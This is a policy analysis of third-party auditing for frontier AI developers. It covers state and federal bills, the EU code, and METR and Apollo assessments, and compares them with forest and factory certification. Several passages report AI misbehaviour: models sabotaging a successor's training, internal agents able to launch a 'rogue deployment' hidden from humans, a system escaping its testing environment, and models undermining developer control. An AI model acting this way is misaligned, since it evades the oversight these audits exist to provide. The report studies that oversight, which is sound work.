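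California's checks on auditors depend mainly on complaints. Anyone can report misconduct through the registry's website, and the agency may then investigate. It can remove an auditor that broke the rules and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants can follow their own professional rules instead, and the state accountancy board investigates them. Neither law requires anything like ASI's yearly inspections of forest certifiers.

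Virginia has not yet decided whether to create such a system. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) ordered a study of whether IVOs would be feasible, what they would cost and whether measurable indicators of AI risk exist. If the commission favored the idea, it also had to consider whether a state agency could license IVOs. Its report was due November 1, 2026. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, published four days before the deadline, anticipated a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study worked as intended.

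### The FRONTIER Act

The federal proposal began as part of a larger bill. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* as a discussion draft in June 2026. The draft would have required every large frontier developer to hire a licensed IVO. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it caused immediate controversy.

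On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The House referred it to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's entry for the bill, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), listed no further action as of early September.

The bill would require two kinds of review, depending on a developer's revenue and AI spending over the previous three years:

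| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Required review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Yearly compliance audit and ongoing IVO assessment |

The spending test covers some companies that the Illinois audit requirement would not. A startup that spent $5 billion on AI over three years but earned only $100 million would be exempt from the Illinois audit but would need the federal compliance audit. It would not need an IVO.

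Both laws apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Under the federal bill, officials could raise this threshold but not lower it, so they could not extend the rules if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

The federal compliance audit closely follows the Illinois one, and the developer would again choose and pay the auditor. One difference is that a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so developers would have less freedom to write one that is easy to meet.

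IVOs would judge whether a developer's safety measures reduce catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. Hadfield proposed judging this kind of outcome, but it is very hard to measure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and might cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. An IVO that puts the chance of disaster at 1% would estimate the expected harm at $10 billion and pass the model, while one that puts it at 10% would estimate $100 billion and fail it. Both estimates could be honest, and the developer could choose which IVO to use.

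An IVO would report at least every six months, sending its findings to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, which would make it harder for the developer to hide them. The Under Secretary could see the full report, unlike officials in Illinois. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it planned to fix any problems, and the IVO would then have seven days to say whether the plan was adequate. The developer would send that opinion to the Under Secretary within 30 days of the original report.

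The bill doesn't directly penalize a developer for rejecting an IVO's recommendation. But an IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then restrict or suspend the model. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90 days, with renewal only after a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day.

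The Under Secretary would license IVOs and would have to revoke an IVO's license if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. An IVO could keep its license if it had reported the problem, recommended an adequate fix and been ignored. This exception would give IVOs a reason to report problems even if that upsets their clients. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. This resembles a back-check, but the bill doesn't require such assessments to be regular or to be done by a different IVO.

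The bill would also shield licensed IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and only if they could prove by clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's willful misconduct caused it. Without some protection, few organizations might do the work, since lawsuits over one disaster could bankrupt them. But with this much protection, a careless IVO would have little to lose except its license and reputation.

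The bill doesn't specify who pays an IVO, though the developer that hires it presumably would. Regulations would set rules on conflicts of interest and on disclosing IVOs' funding. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report each year on whether there were enough IVOs and how independent they were.

If the bill passed, states could no longer impose their own rules on audits, safety disclosures or incident reports for catastrophic AI risks. Trahan's summary names the Illinois law as one of the clause's targets, so the audits due to start there in 2028 might never happen.

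### Outside evaluation in the European Union

The EU's AI Act (2024) requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act itself lets companies do the evaluations in-house.

In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign it agree to use qualified independent evaluators for these models, with two main exceptions. A company doesn't need an outside evaluator if its model is at least as safe as one that has already passed a full assessment, or if the company has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The second exception may matter a lot while there are few qualified evaluators.

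The EU does not license evaluators, and signatories choose their own. But the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act's rules up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, 3% is $300 million, far more than the largest single penalty in Illinois.

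Major American developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

### The rules compared

This table omits Virginia because the state has only ordered a study. The FRONTIER Act columns describe what would happen if Congress passed the bill as introduced.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act compliance audit | FRONTIER Act IVO assessment | EU AI Act and code |
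|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it mandatory? | Yes, yearly from 2028 | No | Yes, yearly | Yes, at least every six months | Only for companies that sign the code, with exceptions |
| Who chooses the auditor? | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Developer, or the Commission for its own evaluations |
| Who pays? | Developer | Normally the developer | Developer | Presumably the developer | Normally the developer |
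| Who licenses and checks the auditor? | Nobody | State agency designates IVOs, registers auditors and handles complaints | Nobody | Commerce Department | No license, but the AI Office can evaluate the model again |
| What is published? | Summary and redacted report | No audit results required | Summary and redacted report | Summary and redacted report | Summaries of the developer's safety reports, where necessary |
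| What follows a failed audit? | Possible lawsuit, with penalties up to $1 million, then $3 million | No penalty under these laws | Possible lawsuit, with penalties up to $1 million a day | A response within 14 days and, if the risk is imminent, possible suspension of the model | Possible order to fix or withdraw the model, or a fine |

### Supporters and opponents

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. In 2024, Anthropic had argued that government, industry and academia should develop third-party testing gradually. By June 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models and a ban on releasing those that failed. He compared this to aviation safety rules. No American law or bill described here goes that far. Anthropic also proposed that evaluators be free to publish their concerns, and that governments or a shared fund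 help pay for their work.

Large developers may also support audits because they can afford them and some already use outside evaluators. Cashore observed that forest companies under strict rules have an incentive to bind their competitors to the same rules. Developers' support is therefore weak evidence that the audits will be demanding, even if their safety arguments are right.

Technology trade associations opposed both California bills. In a letter against AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other groups described the AI auditing field as "virtually non-existent". They wanted auditors to have professional credentials, clear standards and legal accountability first. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded that earlier audit bills had failed mainly because no such framework existed.

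SB 813 would have supplied some of those standards, but the Chamber opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. The Chamber argued that seven commissioners could not know enough to write standards for fields as different as healthcare and transportation, and it preferred established standards bodies with thousands of experts. TechNet objected that developers would face conflicting state rules, pointing to an IVO proposal in Ohio and a pilot program in Connecticut. Both groups commented on the version with the commission, so their objections don't all apply to the final law. Legislators seem to have accepted part of the Chamber's argument, since the final law relies on working groups that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

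Fathom's allies on SB 813 included the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investment firm, and the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group. The Alliance argued that independent experts could update standards more easily than legislators could rewrite a law. The advocacy groups Oakland Privacy and the Transparency Coalition supported the 2025 version of AB 1405, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405*.

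The Transparency Coalition compares AI auditors to accounting firms and cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the books of the energy company Enron, as proof that one fraud can destroy an auditor. But RINA stayed in business after the Ali Enterprises fire and continued its SA8000 audits outside Pakistan, so a failed audit doesn't always destroy the auditor.

Pritzker said states had a responsibility to protect people from AI's dangers because the federal government was unwilling to step in. Newsom cited recent AI incidents and called for national rules (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*).

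The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want those national rules to replace separate state rules. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Scott Franklin argues that limiting the bill to the biggest spenders spares startups. Representative Erin Houchin cites an AI system that broke out of its developer's testing environment that week. Another sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, calls the bill imperfect and only a first step. Fathom also supports the bill and welcomes the prospect of a competitive market in verification.

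The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that researchers still struggle to design AI evaluations that reliably measure what they are meant to, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. Legal requirements that auditors be independent and competent can't make up for a lack of reliable tests. This is a bigger problem for the FRONTIER Act's IVOs, which would have to judge the risk itself, than for Illinois's auditors, who can mostly check whether a company kept its promises.

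## How outside assessment of frontier AI developers has worked so far

Outside organizations have been testing frontier models for several years, and some have read developers' internal safety documents. Almost all of this work is voluntary, and Illinois won't require audits until 2028. Developers largely decide who gets access and what they can see, and can often keep some of the evidence out of the published results. Outside reviewers have still found significant problems, including errors in a developer's own safety report. There is much less evidence that developers changed their models or safeguards in response.

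### What each kind of assessment covers

Most assessments test the model itself. Evaluators might ask it to break into a computer system or answer questions about making a biological weapon, and measure how well it does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks for a test and often get only days.

Outside evaluators mostly test models after developers have added safeguards, as *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) points out. These tests can show that a model refuses to help with a weapon, but not how much it could help someone who got around the safeguards.

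Tests run shortly before release also miss risks that arise earlier. A developer may use a model internally long before releasing it, and a model with goals the developer didn't intend could do damage in that time, for example by sabotaging its successor's training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this as a reason to let evaluators work inside the company. Apollo, which tests models for deception, does this kind of work and so has an interest in the proposal.

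Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also test models before release. They sometimes get deeper access than private evaluators, including to a model's written reasoning. Brundage and colleagues report that developers fixed safety problems found by the two bodies before they released the models. This is some of the clearest evidence that outside testing has had an effect. But governments publish little about their tests, and the UK institute's early results for four leading models didn't name the models, so customers couldn't use the results to choose between them.

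Some outsiders review a developer's risk report instead of testing its models. The developer argues in the report that its models pose little risk, and the reviewer checks whether the evidence supports that argument. A favorable review depends on the evidence the developer chose to provide.

None of these assessments produces a certificate like FSC's or SA8000's. The nearest equivalents are certificates for management systems. ISO/IEC 27001 covers information security, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organization manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities and procedures for assessing risk. A certifier checks that the company has such a system and follows it. A company could hold both certificates and still release a dangerous model, because neither standard limits how dangerous a model can be.

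Anthropic holds an ISO 27001 certificate, and OpenAI has committed to outside audits of its security controls, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025). Conventional security auditing is well established, but methods for checking protections specific to AI, such as those that stop thieves from copying a trained model, are much less developed.

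### Who controls the assessment

Brundage and colleagues call for frontier AI audits that are more demanding than current practice. Outsiders would rigorously check whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true, and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. These auditors would need deep, secure access to non-public information. Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditing of this kind did not yet exist at the end of 2025.

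Most outside assessments relied on public information and products that anyone could use. Evaluators who got more access usually worked under confidential contracts, and developers could substantially influence when the evaluators worked, what they examined and what they published. Evaluators also depended on developers' goodwill for access to the next model, which gave them a reason to soften their criticism.

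These conclusions come from published research and the experience of the paper's more than 40 contributors, not from a systematic count of assessments. Several contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other evaluators. They know the field well, but their employers could benefit if developers had to commission more audits.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, gave a more favorable account in an August 2025 report. The Forum wrote that developers may bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". Assessors can check the developer's own tests and reasoning, or test the model with their own methods. They can also supply expertise that the developer lacks, which the Forum describes as less about evaluating safety claims. A developer's announcement that it worked with outside experts therefore doesn't necessarily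 mean that anyone checked its claims.

The two accounts describe similar practices but differ on whether the developer's control is a problem. As the Forum points out, qualified assessors are scarce and repeating every test would be expensive. But a developer that decides which tests are worth doing can avoid the ones most likely to embarrass it.

Because audits vary widely in depth, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can trust an audit's result. They stress that the costs are very uncertain.

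| Level | Typical length | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model and some internal information about it | Differences between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Some of the model's inner workings, internal safety documents and staff in several departments | Problems in areas they didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
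| AAL-3 | Several years | Any system, decision or relevant employee | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | The whole company, with tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The paper recommends AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 only AAL-1 was achievable, though the paper projected that AAL-2 would be ready by mid-year. Both levels assume that the company isn't actively deceiving its auditors, which factory auditors often couldn't assume.

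Homewood and colleagues discuss the narrower task of checking whether a developer follows its own safety framework. They call this a compliance review and distinguish it from an adequacy review, which evaluates whether the framework is good enough. The audits Illinois requires are mostly compliance reviews.

A compliance review can be very thorough or superficial, and a developer could truthfully advertise either kind as a third-party review. In the paper's "minimalist" version, a large accounting firm looks at material such as published documents and organization charts, and the public learns only that a review took place. In the "comprehensive" version, the firm works with technical experts, examines the company's systems and repeats the review every year. The company publishes a summary and delays some actions, such as releasing a model, until it complies in key areas.

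Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to increase compliance, partly because studies in other fields found that employees perform better when they expect an audit. This finding is a reason to try reviews, but it isn't evidence about AI developers.

### A review of Anthropic's risk report

METR, a nonprofit, has done many of the best-documented assessments. Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI models among the first AAL-1 audits. For that review, Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal documents, answered written questions and let it interview key employees.

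METR later reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. Anthropic gave METR additional nonpublic material, and METR also used evidence from an earlier review. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, that evidence included a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

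METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of people who used the model, but the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

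METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report and published two reviews, one of the original and one that accounted for the expected changes. Readers could therefore see what METR had criticized even if Anthropic later corrected it. However, the expected revision would change only the report, not a model or a safeguard.

### Four developers open their internal models

In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk that AI agents used inside these companies would act against their developers' intentions. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave it access to its most capable internal models and their raw written reasoning.

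According to the summary of findings in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without human knowledge. METR gave each company a private report and published a joint one. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* says the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted it.

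METR says developers have given it access to models and tokens, which are units of model use. It raises its money elsewhere, and in August 2026 it announced funding commitments of about $71 million. It therefore depends much less on any one developer's payments than a forest certifier does on its clients' fees.

### Deeper access and heavier redactions

Later in 2026, METR spent more than 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, or a little over half a person-year. METR interviewed Anthropic's staff about 15 times and examined internal data on computing power, test results and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens.

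METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is plausible, since a detailed account of how a company doubled its rate of progress would be valuable to its competitors. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and to say whether its findings depended on that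 evidence.

Access still let METR learn something the public could not. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less certain in the private version of its report, where it put its best estimate just below two and said "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

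In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR published both documents on November 5, so it is too soon to judge whether Anthropic will change anything in response.

The assessment was about as long as an AAL-2 audit and also included interviews. But it dealt mainly with the pace of research, so it provides little assurance about other matters, such as how well Anthropic protects its models from theft.

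Critics doubt that METR is independent enough to check Anthropic. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke its access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that other evaluators have faced attacks over their links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement.

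METR criticized the February report and disclosed the redactions, which suggests that it isn't simply protecting Anthropic. But it agreed both times that the risk was low, so these cases don't show what would happen if it concluded that a model was too dangerous to release.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving this access. The team's six members worked on Anthropic's premises and used its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).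 Anthropic also named the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise after Amodei did. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the terms appear much more restrictive than the promised "employee level" access.

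According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI with limited access. They will study whether models try to undermine their developers' control and whether anyone would notice. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behavior such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI plans to let METR set its own priorities, but at first only within a single large training run.

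*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's publication terms, which let OpenAI limit a report without rewriting it. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an employee says managers ignored a warning about a model, and there is no written record. If OpenAI won't confirm the account, Apollo can't publish it, but it can say that OpenAI refused and explain how this limits its conclusions.

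Goodfire's role is different because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. He welcomes the program as a whole and considers the assessors good choices, but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise.

Developers have security reasons to limit outside assessors' access. METR, one such assessor, reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers probed METR's computer systems. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information.

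### Which developers came first and whether they changed

Anthropic and OpenAI were among the first developers to form lasting relationships with outside evaluators. Google DeepMind also used outside evaluators but usually didn't name them. Brundage and colleagues describe Meta, Mistral and xAI as less consistent, and knew of no outside testing of Chinese models before release. By May 2025, 12 companies had published safety frameworks. Homewood and colleagues name two, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42, that had committed to outside reviews of whether they followed their frameworks.

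This could be a selection effect, with the most careful developers volunteering first, as happened with well-managed forests in Mexico. But nobody has measured how careful these developers were before they gave evaluators access. They may also have joined because they were larger, had more government customers or wanted to influence future laws. Participation widened in early 2026, when Google and Meta joined METR's exercise. Altman's promise suggests that one developer's commitment can put pressure on a competitor, even if the competitor then offers weaker terms.

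The effect of outside assessment on frontier developers is unknown. No study has compared developers' practices before and after outside assessment with the practices of similar developers that were not assessed, and none has tested whether ISO/IEC 42001 or ISO 27001 certification changed a frontier developer's safety practices.

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, provides the closest evidence. Published in November 2026, it covers 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 findings about frontier models, of which 211 were adverse and pointed to a possible safety hazard in an identifiable model or developer.

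The researchers judged 179 of these findings significant and looked for a public response from the company. They counted only specific, proportionate measures, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, that the company explicitly linked to the finding. They found no such response to 154 of the 179, or 86%. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action.

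Developers may have fixed more problems than have been documented. A company can correct a fault without announcing it or crediting the evaluator, and some evaluators give developers time to fix problems before publishing. Developers privately fixed problems that the British and American government institutes found before release. But some of the 25 findings with a documented response may concern problems that the company would have fixed anyway.

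## What the cases predict for frontier AI and where the comparison fails

Nobody has measured whether outside assessment makes frontier developers safer, so the best evidence about the new audit laws comes from industries with a longer record. That evidence is useful only where those industries' audit arrangements are similar to the ones for AI. A forest company can give up its FSC certificate if audits become too strict, but a textile plant in Gujarat could not legally refuse its yearly audit.

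### Matching each arrangement to a case

Voluntary assessment of AI developers most resembles FSC certification, because the developer decides whether to take part and can stop at any time. California's system of designated IVOs will work the same way. The yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028 and the compliance audits in the FRONTIER Act are closer to Gujarat's audits before the reform, when the law required an audit but each plant chose and paid its auditor.

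The FRONTIER Act's IVOs fit neither case well, since the largest developers would have to hire one from among those with a federal license. *Informing Possible Futures for the use of Third-Party Audits in AI Regulations* (Faveri and Auld, 2023) describes a closer precedent. The EU counts biofuels toward its renewable energy targets only if they meet sustainability rules, such as a minimum saving in greenhouse gas emissions. Producers can prove this through any private scheme approved by the European Commission. The Commission approved seven schemes in 2011. By 2014 there were 19, and businesses and industry associations led a larger share of them. Newer schemes could set their requirements at the EU minimum, and they competed with schemes that had spent money on consulting a wider range of people.

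The Commission later raised its requirements. From 2015, schemes had to report annually on their audits and how they handled violations, and the Commission now expects them to train certifiers. A licensing agency can therefore limit a race to the bottom. But if licensed IVOs compete for developers' business, many will probably offer little more than the license requires.

Some of the most encouraging results came from Gujarat's reformed audits and the Bangladesh Accord. In Gujarat, researchers assigned the auditors and had engineers repeat some of their measurements, and no AI arrangement yet does anything similar. Under the Accord, brands agreed to drop factories that failed inspection, but the largest buyers of AI have not agreed to do the same with developers. We can't expect the same results from AI laws without these features.

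An arrangement can also change from one type to another. In 2022, Auld, Casovan and colleagues described three pathways by which private standards and governments interact, based on what Carleton University's *Governing Artificial Intelligence Through Ethical Standards* calls lessons from private governance for sustainability:

- In "oppose and fend off", companies and campaigners use private standards to keep the state out.
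- In "engage and push", they use private standards to get particular rules into law.
- In "lead and inspire", they use private standards to show governments what regulation could look like.

The first pathway can suit both companies and campaigners. According to Büthe et al., it lets companies keep their autonomy and lets campaigners pressure them directly without waiting for a slow government process. Auld and colleagues found that the second pathway was the most common in AI, and later events fit that finding. Fathom sponsored California's IVO bill, and OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois one.

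The paper also warned that early standards could become entrenched, and that a conspicuous AI failure or growing demand for rules could change the pathway. Two of its authors worked at the Responsible AI Institute, which presents its own certification program as an example of "engage and push", so they had a stake in the subject. The pathways help explain how a voluntary scheme becomes law, but not whether the scheme or the law changes what companies do.

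### Five predictions

The confidence levels below are rough judgments that allow for the differences between AI and the other industries.

| Prediction | Case behind it | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary schemes first certify developers that already do most of what is asked | Well-managed forests were among the first to join FSC in Mexico and Bolivia | Fairly high | Records from before the scheme show that the first members were no more careful than other developers |
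| Auditors chosen and paid by developers under-report failures | Gujarat's auditors passed many more readings than independent engineers did | High that it will happen, low about how much | Independent evaluators repeat a random sample of audits and find no additional failures |
| Stricter voluntary standards cause exits | Forests leave FSC in Isman's simulation of stricter audits, and leading companies withdrew their support in parts of Canada | Moderate | A scheme becomes much stricter and keeps its members for several years, with no law requiring them to stay |
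| Documents and procedures improve more than outcomes | FSC auditors in Mexico asked mostly for minor procedural changes | Fairly high | Independent tests show that audited developers' safeguards improve as much as their paperwork |
| A pass is weak evidence about rare disasters | The Ali Enterprises factory burned three weeks after it received its SA8000 certificate | High | Developers that pass have far fewer near misses than developers that fail |

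### Who joins a voluntary scheme

Nobody recorded how careful developers were before they began working with outside evaluators. Even good records might not show whether the most careful developers join first, because there are so few developers. Suppose three out of six developers join a scheme. If carefulness had nothing to do with joining, there would still be a 1 in 20 chance that the three most careful developers were the ones that joined. Even the clearest possible pattern would only just reach the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The Mexican forest study, by comparison, covered about 3,000 forests.

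A scheme may also attract no applicants. Malta's government launched a voluntary certification program for AI systems in the summer of 2020, expecting demand from government buyers, businesses and consumers. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) reported in May 2021 that no one had applied. Less than a year is a short trial, but the program had its own regulator and a process for accrediting auditors, so a lack of institutions doesn't explain the result.

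FSC could offer forest companies a higher price or access to large retailers. There is little sign that customers pay more for an AI model because outsiders have assessed its safety. The forecast for AI is therefore worse than for forests, because careful developers may join for their own reasons while nothing draws in the others. Brundage and colleagues describe a related problem in which responsible developers pay for safety work and less cautious ones make similar claims at lower cost. They hope that insurers, some of which now exclude AI-related harms, will offer better terms to businesses that use audited models. If that happened on a large scale, it could serve the same purpose as a price premium.

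Cihon and colleagues are more hopeful that certification changes companies. They cite studies of ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management, in which certified companies had more environmental practices and companies with those practices performed better. These are correlations, which would also appear if better-run companies were more likely both to adopt these practices and to seek certification. Other studies they cite found that companies with higher revenues adopted standards more thoroughly because they could afford to. In AI, that would again favor the leading developers.

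Most of the certified forest sites in Sweden failed the standard on protected areas, which is a reason not to be too confident about selection.

### Who leaves when standards tighten

FSC can lose a few forests without much effect on the scheme. If a scheme with five AI developers loses one, it loses a fifth of its members and perhaps a much larger share of the market. Its operators may therefore avoid raising the standard for fear of losing a single company.

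AI developers' prominence could also discourage them from leaving a certification scheme. Few people notice when one forest certificate among thousands is given up, but journalists would report it if a leading AI developer dismissed its evaluators. Developers also have some reason to want their competitors in the scheme, because a disaster at one could hurt them all. Brundage and colleagues point to the Three Mile Island accident, which set back the nuclear industry, and to China's 2008 milk scandal, after which consumers came to distrust other companies too.

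A developer that finds the assessments too demanding therefore has a reason to remain a member but give evaluators less access. OpenAI's first embedded assessments already appear to fall short of what Sam Altman promised. Counting members would not reveal this, so a fair test of the prediction would also have to track how much evaluators can see and publish.

Where the law requires audits, a developer can't simply withdraw, but it can fail to submit a report, as many plants in Gujarat did. In this case, the small number of developers improves the forecast, because an attorney general who expects a handful of reports will notice a missing one.

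### What an auditor will report about its client

Having few clients probably makes auditor capture worse. Suppose two auditors each earn $5 million a year, one from 100 clients that pay $50,000 each and the other from five that pay $1 million each. If a harsh report drives away one client, the first loses 1% of its income and the second loses 20%.

Brundage and colleagues take Enron and the German payments company Wirecard as warnings about auditors that get most of their revenue from a few large clients. The comparison is imperfect because both companies' auditors were giant accounting firms with many other clients. But if one lucrative client can make even a giant firm too lenient, a small AI auditor with five clients is at greater risk.

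Some factors work in the other direction. A developer may have trouble replacing a strict auditor while few organizations are qualified to do the work. Audits of frontier developers will also have many more expert readers than audits of garment factories, although redactions will limit what those readers can check. METR publicly criticized Anthropic's risk report, but METR doesn't depend on Anthropic for income, so this is weak evidence about how paid auditors will behave.

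Under-reporting in AI may also look different from the false readings in Gujarat, where auditors recorded passing figures for plants that exceeded the limit. An Illinois auditor has to judge whether a developer has "substantially" complied with the law, and a lenient auditor can interpret that word generously without writing anything untrue. This makes the size of the effect hard to predict, and it means two honest auditors could disagree about the same developer.

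Re-checks of test results could be more conclusive for AI models than they were for pollution in Gujarat. Pollution varies from day to day, but a developer can store a copy of a model, and a second evaluator can repeat the first one's tests on it as often as necessary. Neither Illinois nor California requires re-checks. If nobody carries them out, auditors could under-report problems for years without anyone being able to show it.

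### Better paperwork and uncertain safety

Cihon and colleagues distinguish two ways certification fails. In "symbol-substance decoupling", the certificate is false. For example, it may state that a developer tested whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, as promised, when the developer never ran the test. In "means-ends decoupling", the certificate is accurate but gives no assurance of safety. This would happen if the developer ran the test, but the test measured textbook knowledge rather than practical help.

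More independent auditors would reduce the first kind of failure but not the second. The Gujarat reform removed most false reports of compliance but did not measurably raise the share of readings within the limit, though it did lower average pollution. The Bangladesh Accord is a stronger counterexample, because factories made extensive physical repairs. But engineers had told those factories exactly what to fix, and buyers threatened to stop buying from those that didn't.

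AI auditors will often lack an equally clear list of repairs. Cihon and colleagues noted in 2021 that methods for verifying the safety and security of AI systems were under development, and reliable tests are still lacking. An auditor who can't tell whether a safeguard is good enough can still check that the developer has a safeguard policy and that the right person signed it. Unsettled standards make the forecast worse, particularly in Illinois, where developers set their own limits.

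Frequent model updates also give auditors a reason to concentrate on a developer's procedures. A forest usually looks much the same a few months after its yearly audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that the conclusions of an AI audit can become misleading within days or weeks, and that companies often update their systems without giving outsiders a chance to reassess them. If a developer updates its main model every month, tests done in January cover only one of the year's 12 versions, but the developer's procedures for approving updates may stay the same all year.

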